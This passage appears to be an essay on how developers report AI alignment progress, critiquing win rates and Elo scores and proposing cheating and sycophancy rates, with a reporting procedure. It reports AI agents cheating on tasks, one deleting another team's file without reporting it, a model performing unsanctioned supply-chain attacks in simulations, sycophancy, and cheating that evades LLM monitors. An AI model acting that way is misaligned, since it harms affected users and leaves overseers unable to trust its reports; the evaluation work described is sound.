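The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, which was explaining a mistake rather than advertising a result. But users had even less information at the launch. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It later admitted that it had put too little information in its release notes, and promised to describe known limitations in future, even for small updates.

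Meta's figure of 1,417 is also uninformative without another model's score from the same leaderboard on the same day, because only differences between Elo scores are meaningful.

### Rates on fixed scenarios

Another way to report progress is to measure how often a model does something undesirable on a fixed set of scenarios. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026 to publish such rates on 17 benchmarks. For one of them, Gray Swan gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and records the share of runs in which each model cheats. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

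A cheating rate is measured for each model separately. Three versions with rates of 14%, 8% and 4% have a definite order, so they can't form a cycle, and adding other models or copies to the list doesn't change that order. A rate is also meaningful by itself, and it stays comparable over time if the scenarios and instructions stay the same. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, in 4.1%. These rates are better evidence of progress on cheating than any win rate between the two models could be.

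These rates are still not conclusive because they come from few scenarios. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. The difference between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1% is too small to mean much. An average can also hide different kinds of behaviour. An agent that always cheated in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, as would one that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. An operator could fix the first agent by finding the situation that triggers the cheating, but the second might cheat anywhere. Gray Swan publishes the data for each environment, which helps readers tell such cases apart.

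Successive versions do not always improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the results, gives these counts:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |

If the runs were independent, the largest difference, between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, is only about 1.3 standard errors. These figures are not evidence of progress, nor do they show that GPT-5.6 Sol was worse than GPT-5.5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a later test with simulated scenarios, in which the newer model did misbehave more often than two of its predecessors.

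The measured rate of cheating also depends on how much of it is detected. AISI uses a language model to read each run and flag cheating, and it treats the results as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. The US standards agency NIST likewise describes its cheating figures as what its current tool detected, not as absolute claims about any model. A new version can therefore seem to have improved when its cheating is only harder to detect. If two versions both cheat in 10% of runs, and the monitor catches 80% of the old version's cheating but only 50% of the new one's, the measured rate falls from 8% to 5%.

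The instructions in a test can affect the result more than the choice of model does. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The average rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. A developer who added these instructions between two releases could report a nearly fourfold improvement without changing the model. Four of the models cheated more under the stricter instructions, so the wording can also change which model looks best.

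Benchmark scores in developers' own documents need the same scrutiny. Kouremetis says Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported pass rates near 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench without an audit for cheating. In Kouremetis's tests under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

A model can also achieve a low rate of misbehavior by doing less. An agent that gives up immediately never cheats, and a model that refuses to discuss a user's opinions never flatters the user about them. Developers should therefore report the share of tasks completed honestly alongside the share in which the model cheated.

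Cycles can return when a reader combines several rates. Each rate ranks the models, but "better on most benchmarks" is a majority vote across benchmarks, and majority votes can be cyclic. The rankings on the tracker conflict. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates, while Google's newest Gemini models are among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

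Developers can train for a known test, so Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private. It also pays for its public tests itself under a conflict-of-interest policy, although Faisal notes that it sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tracker now has a public benchmark for sycophancy, which OpenAI had no launch test for in 2025. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on that benchmark in November 2026.

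### A procedure for reporting progress

A developer who wants to claim progress should decide on the first two steps below before seeing any results.

1. **Name the property and the model.** "Agrees less often with users' false statements" is a claim that others can check, unlike "better aligned". Give the exact version, its settings and its system prompt, and say whether it is the version on release.

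2. **Keep several older versions as opponents.** Good choices are the previous version, the oldest one still in use and the one with the best record on the property. Storing their answers to a fixed set of prompts makes it possible to compare against them after they have gone out of service.

3. **Publish the win-rate matrix and the number of votes behind every cell.** Describe the judges, the prompts, the dates and the treatment of ties. If the judge is a language model, name it and say whether it saw both orders.

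4. **Report the cycle test, whatever the result.** State whether one score per version fits the table, and whether each majority is significant by itself. Add how large a majority the test could have found. With 100 comparisons per pair, it would detect a 55% majority only about a quarter of the time, so finding no cycle would mean little.

5. **Give results by group.** Choose the groups in advance and include the number of votes in each. In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

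6. **Repeat the ranking with a method that works differently.** Ranked pairs and Nash averaging are both good checks on a Bradley-Terry ranking.

7. **Measure the property directly.** Run every version in the matrix on the same scenarios, with the same instructions and the same way of detecting the behaviour. Set a limit beforehand that the new version must meet however much users like it.

For a small team, I would prioritize the direct measurement and a comparison with one older model. The direct measurement would have been the most useful addition in the GPT-4o case, and only a comparison with an older model can show that the newest release loses to it.

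### A weak claim and its corrected version

The table below applies the procedure to the three versions in the running example, with 1,000 comparisons per pair. The sycophancy rates are invented results for 500 prompts in which the user states something false.

| | Weak claim | Corrected claim |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Version 3 is our best-aligned model yet. | Users prefer version 3 to version 2 but not to version 1. It is more sycophantic than version 1, so we do not claim that it is better aligned. |
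| Win rates | Users prefer it to the last version in 70% of comparisons. | Version 3 beats version 2 in 70% (± 3 points) and version 1 in 45% (± 3). Version 2 beats version 1 in 60% (± 3). |
| Cycle test | None | One score per version does not fit (p < 0.001), and all three majorities are significant. |
| Groups | None | English speakers prefer version 1 to version 3 in 61% of comparisons (± 4, 700 votes). Everyone else does so in 41% (± 6, 300 votes). |
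| Other methods | None | Bradley-Terry gives the order 3, 1, 2 and ranked pairs gives 3, 2, 1. Nash averaging gives a three-way tie. |
| Sycophancy | None | Version 3 agrees with 15% of false statements (± 3), version 2 with 12% (± 3) and version 1 with 8% (± 2). |

The 70% in the weak claim is correct, and version 3 comes first under two of the three ranking methods, but neither fact supports the conclusion about alignment. Sycophancy rose 7 points from version 1 to version 3, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The 3-point rise from version 2 to version 3 could be chance, so a developer who compared sycophancy in only those two versions would have missed the change.

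The corrected claim could still support releasing version 3. Most users outside the English-speaking group prefer it to version 1, and the developer may be able to reduce the sycophancy without losing what those users like.

### The cost, and the demand for one number

A sample of 617 comparisons per pair is enough to detect a 55% majority. At that sample size, testing a new release against three older versions takes about 1,850 comparisons, or 3,700 calls to a judge model that sees each pair of answers in both orders. The developer can reuse the older versions' results against each other as long as the prompts and the judge stay the same. If the judge changes, the developer has to repeat those three pairs too, which doubles the number of comparisons. A company with millions of users can easily collect this many human votes, but a small laboratory may have to rely on a judge model and check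 a sample of its verdicts against human judgments.

Testing against more opponents also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the new version is exactly as good as three older ones, three independent tests at the 5% level have a 14% chance of wrongly showing at least one loss. The developer should use a stricter threshold or repeat any surprising comparison with new prompts.

Developers' incentives are a bigger obstacle than cost. A table showing that users prefer last year's model is bad publicity, and once a developer retires old versions, outsiders can't produce such a table themselves. If developers published the stored answers, others could repeat the comparisons with their own judges.

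Many readers will look at only one number, and journalists and buyers have good reasons to want one. Readers who rely on a Bradley-Terry rating are also relying on a choice between voting rules, usually without knowing it. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rating rewards answers that do reasonably well against most alternatives, and that critics think this favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

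The new version's lowest win rate against any older version is a better headline figure for a claim of progress than its win rate against the previous version. In the running example it is 45%, and any figure reliably below 50% means that users prefer some earlier release. However, the lowest of several noisy results tends to be too low. If the new version and three older ones were equally good, with 617 comparisons against each, the lowest win rate would be about 48% on average, so the figure should be reported with a margin of error that allows for this.

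If the claim is about alignment, the headline number should be the rate for the property itself, given with the rate for the best earlier version. In the example, that would be "agrees with 15% of false statements, up from 8% in version 1". This is as short as a win rate, and readers can understand it without knowing about rating systems.
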